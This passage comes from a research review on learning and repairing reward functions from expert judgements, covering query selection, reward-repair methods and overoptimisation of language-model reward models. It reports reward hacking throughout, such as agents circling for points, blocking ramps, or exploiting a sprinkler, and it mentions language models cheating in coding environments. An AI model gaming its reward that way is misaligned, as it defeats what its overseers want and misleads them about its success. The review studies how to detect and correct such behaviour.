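Here $\tilde\pi$ is the policy the robot would learn next without asking, and $\pi^*_{o,R}$ is the one it would learn if the expert gave the outcome a rating of $R$. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how different the two policies are. The robot averages this divergence over the ratings it predicts the expert might give. It asks about the outcome with the highest average, if that average exceeds a set threshold.

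In a simulated reaching task, this rule needed fewer questions to perform as well as the one from the grasping experiment. Its questions also stopped once the policy had settled, after about 400 attempts, while the older rule went on refining the reward model. When the task was to swing a pendulum upright, the newer rule needed less than half as many questions as the older one. A real robot then learned the swing in all three trials, with an average of about eight ratings per trial.

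The rule's weakness is that it relies on the current reward model to predict the expert's ratings. If the model gives a reward hack a high score with little uncertainty, the predicted ratings will all be high and none will change the policy. The system will then stop querying the expert just when the expert could correct the error, so it still needs some randomly chosen questions.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat two reward functions as equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour. Their method takes pairs of reward functions that fit the expert's answers so far and compares the behaviour they lead to. It then chooses the question whose answer should, on average, make that behaviour most similar across the pairs that still fit. In the convoy example, two reward functions that differ only on night driving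 rank the roads in the same order, so the method would treat them as equivalent and choose a question about villages.

The designer chooses the measure of similarity, such as whether two rewards rank a set of trajectories the same way. That set should represent the conditions in which people will use the system. If some convoys could later travel by day, the set would include daytime trips, and the question about night driving would become worth asking.

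Ellis and colleagues tested this idea by asking questions in one setting and using the learned reward in another. In one experiment, they asked where a robot arm should hold a spoon when feeding a patient, then used the learned reward for a different make of arm. In another, they asked about the quality of comments in an online forum for veterinary advice, then used the learned reward in a philosophy forum. The method beat information gain in both cases, and by up to 85 percent across all their experiments. Programs answered the questions, including those about the real forum comments. About 95 percent of their answers agreed with the hidden reward, but human judges may be less consistent.

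An alternative is the maximum-regret method, which Ellis and colleagues credit to Wilde and colleagues (2020). It finds the two plausible rewards for which acting on one when the other is correct would lose the most, then shows the expert the best trajectory for each. This targets the final choice directly, but the system has to find the best trajectory for every reward it considers, which is often too slow.

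*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) has clinicians compare pairs of patient outcomes. The best treatment policy depends only on the proportion of each kind of patient for whom treatment gives the preferred outcome, so the method chooses the comparison that should reveal most about that proportion. Researchers who want to understand the clinicians' values for their own sake would need different questions. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction for learning from demonstrations. A system that chooses questions to learn as much as possible about the reward may ask about states it already knows to avoid, which is useful only if the reward itself is of interest.

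### Inventing outcomes before they happen

The grasping robot could ask only about grasps it had already made. ReQueST, the method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, instead creates trajectories of its own with a learned model of the environment. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. ReQueST searches for trajectories with four different objectives:

| Objective | What the labels can reveal |
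|---|---|
| Greatest disagreement among four reward models | Behaviour that past labels leave unsettled |
| Highest predicted reward | Bad behaviour that the reward model rates as good |
| Lowest predicted reward | Whether the model has the right idea of unsafe behaviour |
| Greatest difference from past queries | Kinds of behaviour nobody has judged |

Searching for the highest predicted reward can reveal reward hacking, even if all the reward models share the error.

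This happened in one of the three test tasks, where an agent had to reach a goal on a map and avoid a trap. The first examples showed an agent moving up and to the right until it reached the goal, so the reward model predicted that going further in that direction would also be good. ReQueST created queries in the far corner, the simulated user labelled them neutral, and the error disappeared. The final reward model identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Other methods could only use queries about places the agent had visited in training, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

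The researchers designed this task to favour invented queries. During training, the agent started far from the trap and rarely came near it, but in the test it started close to the trap. ReQueST could ask about any point on the map, including the trap. When the test conditions matched the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse.

In another task, the system had to recognise handwritten digits from 0 to 4 after training on 5 to 9, and ReQueST again did much better than the other methods. Its advantage in a car-racing game is more persuasive, because the training and test conditions were the same. The car rarely left the road in the other methods' training data, so they had few examples of unsafe driving.

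The most useful objective depended on the task. Dropping the search for disagreement hurt performance on the digits and the map. In the racing game, dropping the search for low predicted reward hurt most, because that search supplied the missing examples of driving off the road. The search for novelty helped with the digits at first, but later it wasted questions on images that looked much the same to a person.

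Invented outcomes must also make sense to the expert. ReQueST can favour trajectories that are likely under its model of the environment, but this makes the questions less informative. Unrealistic queries worked best on the map, where any point is easy to label. They produced strange images in the racing game, where queries that followed the model's predictions worked best. All the users were programs, so the experiments don't show how well a person would judge an invented scene.

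### Learning what a policy will do

ReQueST needs a model in advance, and sometimes nobody can build one. An exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps a person walk, affects each wearer differently, so its designers can't know how a setting will work for someone until that person tries it.

Park and Collins (2026) fit two models at once in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. One predicts the outcomes of each setting for a particular user, and the other predicts which outcomes that user prefers. For each query, the user tries a new setting and compares it with the previous one. As the outcome model improves, the system gets better at finding settings that will make the comparison informative.

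To choose the next setting, the system simulates trying a candidate. It predicts the outcome and the user's answer, then updates both models as if those predictions were real data. It then calculates how much this would reduce its uncertainty about other settings that are hard to compare with the current one. Park and Collins tested this rule, which they call boundary lookahead, on 30 simulated users whose preferences depended on eight outcomes. The table shows how many queries each rule needed for the system to predict 90 percent of preferences correctly.

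| Selection rule | Queries | Time at 2 minutes per query |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Information gain | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Almost 14 hours is still a lot to ask of anyone, but the test included many pairs of options that the user valued almost equally. When the options differed more clearly, about 50 queries were enough, and these would take less than two hours. That would be sufficient for many decisions, since choosing the slightly worse of two similar settings does little harm.

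Information gain became less reliable as the number of outcomes grew, and with the largest number tested it needed more queries than random selection. Park and Collins suggest that it tended to select queries from parts of the outcome space with little data, where the plausible rewards disagreed only because they were extrapolations. After 1,000 queries, boundary lookahead chose final settings about as well as information gain did, and it chose better ones when the researchers later restricted which settings were allowed, as a new device or a safety rule might.

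No selection rule could make up for an outcome the system didn't measure. Leaving out outcomes that mattered to the user sharply increased errors, while adding irrelevant ones did only modest harm. Park and Collins have not yet tested the method on people.

### Asking about what the expert failed to convey

Experts often teach a system something before they answer its first question. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may carefully keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to other people. The robot may then infer that this distance hardly matters and have to use its early questions to correct the mistake.

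In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) correct the robot's beliefs before it asks anything. The robot first sorts the task's features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they taught poorly, and those that are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have almost no effect on the reward. Most of its remaining uncertainty then concerns the poorly taught features, so ordinary information gain selects questions about them. The robot can also explain each question by saying which feature it is unsure about and asking the person to concentrate on it.

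In simulation, a robot arm carried a utensil near a stove or coffee near a laptop. The researchers tried 20 combinations of one or two poorly taught features. The corrected beliefs improved the result over standard information gain by an average of 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. The largest improvement, 30.8 percent, came after four questions in one combination. When the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

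In the user study, 12 participants each answered ten questions about each of two coffee-carrying tasks in all four conditions, with or without corrected beliefs and with or without explanations. Correcting the beliefs and adding explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together than separately. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the participants' workload. However, the researchers told the robot which feature was poorly taught, so the study didn't test whether it could work this out. They also gave participants the goals of the task, so the robot was learning a reward the researchers had chosen.

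Explanations have a drawback. If people consider only the distance to a person, the robot can't learn from their answers how to trade that distance against the safety of the laptop. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, explained questions helped at first, but the results got worse as the robot asked more of them. One participant in the user study also preferred to balance the features without guidance.

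This matters even more if the expert is there to catch unexpected failures. A commander who has been told to look at fuel use may overlook a convoy stopping in a dangerous place. It would be sensible to ask for an overall judgement first and explain the system's uncertainty afterwards, or to omit the explanation for some questions.

### Score, comparison or correction?

The form of a question limits how much information the answer can give. A choice between two outcomes gives at most one bit. Daniel and colleagues used scores partly because psychological experiments suggest that people judging something that varies in one dimension can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits, enough to distinguish about 3 to 15 levels. Scores can also show how much better one grasp is than another, whereas a comparison shows only which is better.

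Scores are especially useful when every outcome might be unacceptable. If both convoys in a comparison lose a vehicle, the commander can still pick the better one, but the system may never learn that both were failures. A low score or an "unsafe" label would make this clear. The expert can also compare each new run with one from a reference policy whose quality they already know.

Comparisons work well when differences are small or the expert has no natural scale, but they can take longer because the expert may have to watch two runs for each answer. Park and Collins avoid this by comparing each new setting with the one before it, so each new trial produces an answer. That works only if the expert remembers the previous outcome well.

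Asking for a correction is better than asking for a preference when the system produces nothing good and the expert knows what it should have done. Choosing between two bad routes won't reveal a better one that the system has never tried. How much extra work a correction takes depends on the task. Merker and colleagues compared people who answered preference questions with an earlier group who corrected a robot arm by physically guiding it. On a 100-point scale, average physical demand was 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the corrections. Overall workload was 17.4 for the questions and 24.2 for the corrections, a difference that could be due to chance and that almost disappeared when physical demand was left out. Correcting a route by moving a line on a screen might therefore be little more tiring for a planner than comparing two routes.

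A system can also choose the form of each question as it goes. *QUIVER* (2026) chooses among two kinds of preference question and a new test of a candidate design by dividing the expected benefit of each by the resources it requires. Suppose a comparison should provide 0.5 bits of information and takes one minute, while a correction should provide 2 bits and takes five. The comparison is the better choice, at 0.5 bits per minute against 0.4. If the correction took only three minutes, it would be the better choice, at about 0.67 bits per minute.

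This calculation has the same weakness as information gain, since information about night driving is useless if every route runs at night, even when it is easy to get. *QUIVER* also measures the benefit of a question in bits and the benefit of a new test in expected utility, so the balance between asking and testing depends on how the designer scales the two measures.

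## Can a few judgements repair a misspecified reward?

After an expert rejects a system's behaviour, its designers have to decide whether to replace the surrogate reward or repair it. Replacing it discards what it gets right. The traffic surrogate that led cars to park on a highway ramp correctly favoured moving traffic over a jam, and its main fault was how it treated the cars on the ramp. A reward model trained from scratch has to learn from the expert that moving traffic is better than a jam, as well as how to treat the cars on the ramp. But if the designers repair the surrogate, any other faults remain until the expert sees behaviour that exposes them.

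### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned their argument that a written reward is only evidence of the true objective into a method, inverse reward design. Given the written reward $\hat r$, a robot weighs each candidate $r$ for the true reward by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid \hat r) \propto P(\hat r \mid r)\,P(r)$$

Here $P(r)$ is the candidate's probability before the robot considers the written reward. $P(\hat r \mid r)$ is the chance that a designer who wanted $r$ would write $\hat r$. It is high if $\hat r$ leads to behaviour that scores well under $r$ in the environment the designer had in mind.

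Suppose the robot considers three possibilities equally likely: entering lava loses 10 points, makes no difference, or gains 10 points. The designer was thinking only of maps without lava, so all three explain the written reward equally well, and each keeps a probability of one third. Entering lava is then worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximised average reward would take a shortcut through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan cautiously, giving more weight to the bad possibilities. In their gridworld tests, this kept robots out of lava they would have entered by taking the written reward literally.

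This requires no further answers from an expert, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that it assumes the written reward leads to near-optimal behaviour in the setting it was meant for. That assumption fails in CoastRunners, where the points led to circling in the game they came from. A robot using this method would conclude that the designers probably wanted circling.

### Adding a correction to the surrogate

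If the surrogate fails in its own setting, someone has to supply new information. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed Preference-Based Reward Repair, or PBRR, to get it from comparisons. The true reward always equals the surrogate plus some correction, so the method learns only the correction, $g$:

$$r_{\text{repaired}}(s, a, s') = \hat r(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

A neural network computes $g$ from the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$. Each round has three steps:

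1. Train a policy on the repaired reward. In the first round $g$ is zero, so this is the original surrogate.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy, and ask the expert to compare runs of one with runs of the other.
3. Refit $g$ to all the answers so far.

The reference policy can be an old system, a set of rules of thumb or an imitation of a few human examples. It doesn't have to be good, because the expert only needs something to compare with the behaviour the surrogate currently encourages.

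To see how much a single comparison can do, suppose a planning system can choose between four routes and the reference policy always takes route C.

| Route | Surrogate reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C (reference policy) | 5 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 9 |

The system picks A. The expert compares it with C and prefers C, so the correction lowers A's reward to below 5 and leaves the other rewards unchanged. D now has the highest reward and is in fact the best route. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that with $n$ options arranged like this, a learner that compares random pairs needs $n/2$ comparisons on average, because a pair helps only if it includes A. With 1,000 routes, that is an average of 500 comparisons instead of one.

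In the same example, the method can also miss the best route. Suppose B is really worth 12. The system still switches to D after one comparison, and the expert then prefers D to C. The surrogate also ranks D above C, so the method makes no further correction and never tries B. Its final route is still better than the reference policy's.

A residual reward model, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2025, also adds a learned correction to a surrogate, but the expert compares pairs of runs from the current policy. The method selects the pairs whose outcome it predicts with the least certainty. It worked well on robotic manipulation tasks, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that it failed in a gridworld where the agent has to water tomatoes. The surrogate there also rewards the agent for standing at a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered.

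Under the residual model, every run headed for the sprinkler. The simulated expert preferred the runs that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward for the tomatoes near the sprinkler. The next policy stayed in the same corner, and no comparison involved the tomatoes elsewhere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the surrogate rewards in robotics worked because they already led to real progress on the task.

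### Why the correction mostly lowers rewards

A comparison shows that the rewards of two runs are in the wrong order, but a correction can reverse them by lowering one reward or raising the other. Suppose the surrogate gives 10 points to a run in which cars block the ramp and 6 to a run of the reference policy, and the expert prefers the reference run. Taking 5 points from the blocked-ramp run or adding 5 to the reference run would put the reference run ahead by one point. In both cases, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the expert's answer a probability of 0.73.

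PBRR favours taking points away. It chooses $g$ to minimise a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^{+} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}^{-}$$

The preference loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual penalty for giving the expert's answers a low probability. The other two parts depend on whether the original surrogate ranked a pair as the expert did:

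$$\mathcal{L}^{+} = \frac{1}{|D^{+}|}\sum_{D^{+}} \big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}^{-} = \frac{1}{|D^{-}|}\sum_{D^{-}} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

$D^{+}$ contains the pairs of runs on which the surrogate and the expert agree, and $D^{-}$ contains the pairs on which they disagree. The total correction to the reward along a run is $g(\tau)$. The agreement penalty $\mathcal{L}^{+}$ discourages any correction to runs that the surrogate already ranks correctly. The disagreement penalty $\mathcal{L}^{-}$ discourages corrections to the run the expert preferred, but not to the one the expert rejected. In the traffic example, raising the reference run's total reward by 5 points incurs a penalty of 25, while lowering the total reward of the run with the blocked ramp by 5 incurs none.

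This assumes that surrogates usually fail by rewarding something too much, such as collecting a repeatable bonus or exploiting a simulator bug. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking are of this kind. If so, the repair should remove the excess reward and leave the rest unchanged. Raising the reward for the reference policy's behaviour would teach the system to copy a policy that may be mediocre. In the gridworld, the reference policy watered only some of the tomatoes, and without the two extra penalties the agent learned to visit those tomatoes and ignore the others.

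The agreement penalty can preserve a reward that needs correcting, because a surrogate can rank two runs correctly for the wrong reason. For example, it may prefer the safer convoy only because that convoy was also faster. PBRR therefore reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ over successive rounds, so that the expert's answers eventually outweigh the assumption.

### What the theorems guarantee

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove guarantees for two versions of PBRR. One version keeps a list of all policies that might still be best, given the expert's answers so far. If comparing some pair on the list would be more informative than the usual comparison with the reference policy, by more than a set factor, the expert compares runs from that pair instead.

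The guarantee for this version bounds cumulative regret, the total true reward lost over all rounds because the compared policies were not the best. It assumes that a run's true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with bounded values and weights, and that the expert's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. Ignoring logarithmic factors, cumulative regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. The bound on the average loss per round therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

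An earlier method that learns without any surrogate has the same guarantee, with a slightly better constant. So the theorem shows that starting from a bad surrogate does no lasting harm, but not that it reduces the number of questions the expert must answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested the result in three random environments with six states each, where regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ in the second half of 50,000 rounds. They had to use a much narrower margin of uncertainty than the theory prescribes, because with too wide a margin the method would never have ruled out any policy.

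Keeping such a list is impossible in complicated tasks, so the main experiments used the simpler version, which always compares the current policy with the reference policy. The regret theorem doesn't cover this version, but a different theorem shows that whenever the policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy.

The proof measures each run by how far its actions fell short of the best ones available. A policy that is optimal for the repaired reward never falls short under that reward, so its runs rank at least as high as the reference policy's. If the repaired reward orders the two policies' runs as the expert does, the optimal policy's runs must also rank at least as high under the true reward.

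The theorem needs strong assumptions. The expert must never make a mistake, must judge runs by how far their actions fell short instead of by their total reward, and must compare every run of one policy with every run of the other. The repaired reward must fit all the expert's answers, and the extra penalties must shrink to zero. Even then, how reassuring the result is depends on how good the reference policy is, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will converge.

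### Tests on four simulated tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four tasks in which an agent that maximises the surrogate behaves badly. Three come from Pan and colleagues' work on misspecified rewards. In the insulin task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues swapped the two original rewards, so that health is the true objective and cost is the surrogate.

| Task | Flaw in the surrogate | Result of maximising it | Comparisons per round |
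|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Cheap treatment at the patient's expense | 1,521 |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Gridworld | Pays the agent for standing at the sprinkler | The agent never waters all the tomatoes | 361 |

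A program simulated the expert in all four tasks because real experts would have cost too much at this scale. It compared whole runs by their true reward, with some random errors. The reference policies in the three larger tasks imitated, respectively, real governments' pandemic strategies, a few runs of a simple insulin controller and a few runs of a standard model of human driving.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with several other methods. One kept the original surrogate and penalised the agent for straying from the reference policy. Others learned a reward from scratch, with or without such a penalty, and the rest were residual reward models. The researchers used the true reward to choose the best kind and strength of penalty for the methods that had one, but did not use it to tune PBRR.

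True return is scaled so that the reference policy scores 0 and an agent trained directly on the true reward scores 1. PBRR ended above 0 in every task, so it did more than copy the reference policy. After two rounds of comparisons, it was well ahead of all the other methods in three tasks and matched learning from scratch in the fourth, traffic. With the full query budget, it matched or beat every other method in all four tasks.

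These results first came from three random seeds, which is few for methods this variable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then added six more, though they ran these for fewer rounds in the larger tasks. They discarded the two best and two worst seeds at each point and averaged the other five. In every task except traffic, PBRR was significantly better than each competitor in at least one round. No competitor was significantly better than PBRR at any point after the first round of comparisons.

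PBRR was also steadier in three of the tasks, where the other methods sometimes got worse as they received more answers, then recovered. In the gridworld, an agent that learned from scratch had seen 1,800 comparisons in which runs that visited more tomatoes always won. It learned to treat being on a tomato square as good in itself, and stayed on one. These temporary drops in performance are a serious problem in practice, because people who can't measure the true reward won't know which round's policy to keep.

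PBRR may need more than "a few" judgements. At one minute per comparison, each round would take about 6 hours for traffic, 25 for insulin and 104 for the pandemic task. A real pandemic planner would probably need more than a minute to compare two runs of 192 steps each.

The expert may need to make fewer judgements than the number of comparisons suggests. The number of comparisons per round is always a square, which is consistent with comparing every run of one policy with every run of the other. With 19 runs of each policy, an expert could score the 38 runs on a consistent scale, and those scores would imply all 361 comparisons. A round of the pandemic task would take 158 scores. But the simulated expert made its errors independently in every comparison, so they partly cancelled out. A real expert who misjudged one run could get all 19 comparisons involving it wrong.

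### Which parts of the repair matter

Both the choice of comparisons and the loss contribute to these results. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the three-part loss with the preference loss alone, PBRR became less stable and earned less true reward in every task. Residual reward models trained with the three-part loss still needed more comparisons than PBRR in every task except traffic. Removing just one of the two penalties made a difference only in the medical tasks, where the agreement penalty mattered more for the pandemic and the disagreement penalty mattered more for insulin.

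In another variant, half the comparisons were between runs of the current policy. This slowed early progress in the gridworld and the pandemic task and led to a later decline in the insulin task, but it eventually produced a better pandemic policy. Comparisons with the reference policy seem more useful early on, while comparisons within the current policy may help refine it later.

Even an untrained reference policy with random settings left performance largely unchanged. This probably depends on how bad the reward hack is. If a hack still gives better results than aimless behaviour, the expert will prefer it to a random policy's runs. The surrogate will also score the hack higher, so the agreement penalty will preserve it. A reasonably competent reference policy would be safer.

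The quality of the surrogate matters much more. PBRR failed to find a near-optimal policy in the gridworld when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave it a random neural network instead of a written reward. They recommend learning from scratch if nobody can write a reward with some information about the goal.

Surrogates that are too harsh violate the assumption behind the loss, but they caused less trouble. In the gridworld, PBRR needed more comparisons when the surrogate wrongly penalised visits to three tomatoes, but it still came close to the best result. In traffic, it took one round to repair a surrogate that had no reward for speed. PBRR was also tested on a pandemic surrogate whose penalty for critical cases was 20 times too small. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe this surrogate as too harsh as well, but a penalty that is too small makes a reward too generous by their own definition.

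Expert errors also limit how well a few judgements can repair a reward. In the gridworld, PBRR tolerated slightly noisier answers but did worse when the researchers doubled the noise. Doubling the noise reduces an expert's chance of judging a given pair correctly from, for example, 90 percent to 75 percent.

Designers often retrain a system, so a repaired reward should also work for new agents. New policies trained on PBRR's repaired rewards came close to the best true return in all three larger tasks. Longer training did not hurt performance in the traffic task and improved it in the pandemic task. But the insulin policy got worse with much longer training, which suggests that the correction had removed only the incentives that policies found during the repair.

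### Marking bad behaviour and explaining it

A comparison shows which run is worse, but not which part of the run made it worse. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents ITERS, a method that lets the user point to the fault directly. After each period of training, ITERS shows the user the ten runs that score highest on the current reward. The user marks any stretch of unwanted behaviour and explains the objection by naming a feature of the situation, an action or a rule, such as "more than five orders in a week".

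The program then makes 10,000 variants of each marked stretch as training examples, keeping what the user named and randomising everything else. A neural network learns from these examples to predict how often the user has marked that kind of behaviour, and the agent receives a penalty in proportion. If the behaviour persists, the user marks it again and the penalty grows.

| Task | Missing from the surrogate | Average number of marks |
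|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal in a small gridworld | A penalty for turning on the spot | 3 |
| Managing stock | The cost of deliveries | 4.3 |
| Driving on a highway | A penalty for changing lanes | 123.3 |

In the gridworld, the surrogate deducted a point for each step forward but nothing for turning, so the agent turned on the spot and never reached the goal. With ITERS, the agents in the gridworld and the stock task learned to perform about as well as agents trained on the true reward, and the highway agent learned to change lanes as rarely as one trained on the true reward.

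The three marks came from 50 rounds of ten runs each, so a real user might have had to watch 500 runs to make them. The user was also a program, written with exact knowledge of what the reward was missing. In the stock task, its explanation was the rule the agent was meant to follow, and a person who can state such a rule could write the penalty by hand. The highway result may be more typical of an expert's work, because there the explanation only named the relevant feature, the car's position across the lanes. Gajcin and colleagues attribute the higher number of marks in the highway task to the many ways a car can change lanes too often.

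Someone also has to choose the penalty's strength. On the highway, only the strongest of three settings worked within 50 rounds. In the gridworld, the strongest of four was not the fastest, probably because it discouraged good actions too. Gajcin and colleagues tried these settings by hand, with three random seeds for each, and judged the results against an agent trained on the true reward. In a real project, the expert would also have to judge how well each setting worked.

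### Correcting actions while keeping the surrogate

An expert's corrections can also make up for a faulty surrogate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the expert sees a short stretch of a run and can pick a moment in it and name a better action, or make no correction if everything looks fine.

Their method doesn't change the reward. It changes the agent's estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. For each corrected state, training reduces the loss

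$$\max_a \big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a^L,a)\big] - Q(s,a^L)$$

where $a^L$ is the expert's action, and the margin $\ell$ is 0 for that action and a fixed positive number for all others. Suppose the agent values accelerating at 5 and braking at 3, the expert says to brake, and the margin is 1. The loss is $6 - 3 = 3$, and it reaches zero only when braking is worth at least one point more than accelerating. The agent then goes back to learning from the surrogate, with this loss still in force. Ordinary reinforcement learning carries the new values back to earlier states, so the agent also learns to avoid situations that lead to the mistake.

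Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and highway driving, with corrections for at most 1 percent of the agent's steps. The table shows average game scores for the larger of two query budgets.

| Game | Surrogate alone | Corrections alone | Both | Simulated expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2 | 25 | 62 | 66 |
| Seaquest | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 13,259 | 23,344 | 26,866 |
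| MsPacman | 1,774 | 3,052 | 3,188 | 3,540 |

Using both worked best in all four games, and in Seaquest the agent outscored its simulated expert. However, the simulated experts for the Atari games had learned from the same surrogate reward. These games therefore test whether corrections speed up learning, but provide little evidence about whether corrections can overcome a wrong goal.

The highway task is a better test of repair because Jiang and colleagues combined one simulated expert with several different surrogates. With 1,500 corrections, the agent drove much like the expert with each surrogate, while agents that learned from the surrogates alone were unstable. The surrogate could also make up for the expert's mistakes. The agent performed well when up to a quarter of the corrections were random, and when half were random it still drove much better than the expert who gave them.

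Jiang and colleagues also ran a small study using 500 corrections from real people. In Pong, the combined method scored 7.8, compared with −11.3 for imitating the corrections alone. On the highway, where the surrogate penalised only crashes, cars trained with both drove slightly faster and crashed in 22 percent of runs instead of 41 percent. That is still far too many crashes, but the study is direct evidence that combining people's imperfect corrections with a crude surrogate can work better than using the corrections alone.

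Since the surrogate stays wrong, a new agent would have to learn from the corrections all over again. The designers also have no repaired reward they could inspect to see what the expert has changed. A correction to the reward, such as PBRR's, is easier to reuse.

### Using the surrogate only to reduce noise

All these methods except inverse reward design let the surrogate influence the agent's goal and rely on the expert to remove the harmful part of that influence. In 2025, Liu, Neary and colleagues proposed an alternative, multi-fidelity policy gradients, which takes the goal entirely from the scarce true judgements and uses the surrogate only to make them more precise.

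A policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy would increase its expected reward most. The agent estimates it by averaging over runs, and with only a few runs the average is very noisy. Let $X_i$ be the estimate from run $i$ using the true reward, and $Y_i$ the matching estimate using the cheap one. With $n$ runs of the expensive kind and a much larger number $N$ of additional cheap ones, the combined estimate is

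$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i - c\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} Y'_j\right)$$

where $Y'_j$ are the estimates from the additional cheap runs. Statisticians call this a control variate. Both averages in the brackets estimate the same quantity, so their difference is zero on average, however wrong the cheap reward is. For any fixed $c$, it therefore can't bias the result. What it does reveal is whether the few expensive runs happened to be unusually lucky or unlucky.

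The same formula is easier to follow when applied to a policy's average score. Suppose an expert scores ten runs and gives them an average of 4.0. The surrogate's average is 7 on the same ten runs but only 6 on 10,000 others. The ten runs were probably better than usual, so the expert's average is probably too high. With $c = 0.8$, the combined estimate is $4.0 - 0.8 \times (7 - 6) = 3.2$.

With the best choice of $c$ and a very large $N$, the variance falls to $1 - \rho^2$ of its original value, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores. If $\rho$ is 0.9, 19 percent of the variance remains, so the ten judgements give as precise an estimate as about 53 would without the surrogate. If the surrogate is unrelated to the true reward, the best $c$ is zero and the estimate is the average of the expert's scores.

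A surrogate's usefulness depends only on the square of the correlation, so one that is exactly backwards is as useful as one that is right, although an agent trained directly on the backwards one would learn the worst possible behaviour. In the example, reversing the surrogate would change its averages to −7 and −6 and $c$ to −0.8, and the combined estimate would still be 3.2. Liu and colleagues tested their method with a surrogate environment whose rewards ran opposite to the true ones, and the method could still learn an effective policy.

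Those experiments used simulated robots, and the samples for the real task came from a simulator, with no human judging outcomes. Replacing that simulator with an expert would be hard because a policy gradient needs new samples whenever the policy changes. At ten judgements per update, 1,000 updates would require 10,000 judgements. The expert would also have to score every outcome on a consistent scale, since the formula averages numbers.

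The control variate seems better suited to checking a policy than to training one. If a clinician scores ten randomly chosen runs of a finished policy, the surrogate's scores for thousands of other runs could make the estimate of its true performance much more precise. The precision would depend on how closely the surrogate's scores correlate with the clinician's, which ten runs can measure only roughly. The estimate could also be far too high if those ten runs don't include a rare disaster.

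## Do repeated judgements stop language models from exploiting their reward?

Repeated judgements have made language models exploit their reward much less, but haven't always stopped it. In one experiment, four rounds of fresh comparisons brought a learned reward much closer to the true one, but some overoptimisation remained. In two coding environments, a limited number of reliable checks almost eliminated cheating when researchers chose carefully which answers to check, but failed when they chose at random. All of these experiments used a program or an answer key instead of a human expert.

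### Overoptimising a fixed reward model

A language model can write many different answers, so it has many chances to find some that a reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this problem with a simulated expert, because human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed. The simulated expert was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and its scores counted as the true reward. It compared pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. The researchers then tracked the true reward as they optimised a language model against each small reward model.

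They optimised the surrogate reward using reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest surrogate reward. With both methods, the true reward first rose and then fell, while the surrogate reward kept rising.

The curves followed simple formulas. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in true reward is then

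$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The ideal $n$ is then about 150, which gives a gain of 1. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a gain of only 0.66, although the chosen answer has a higher surrogate reward. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it with a test up to 60,000.

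The true reward fell, so this wasn't the benign form of Goodhart's law from the search through 1,000 plans, where the true value keeps rising.

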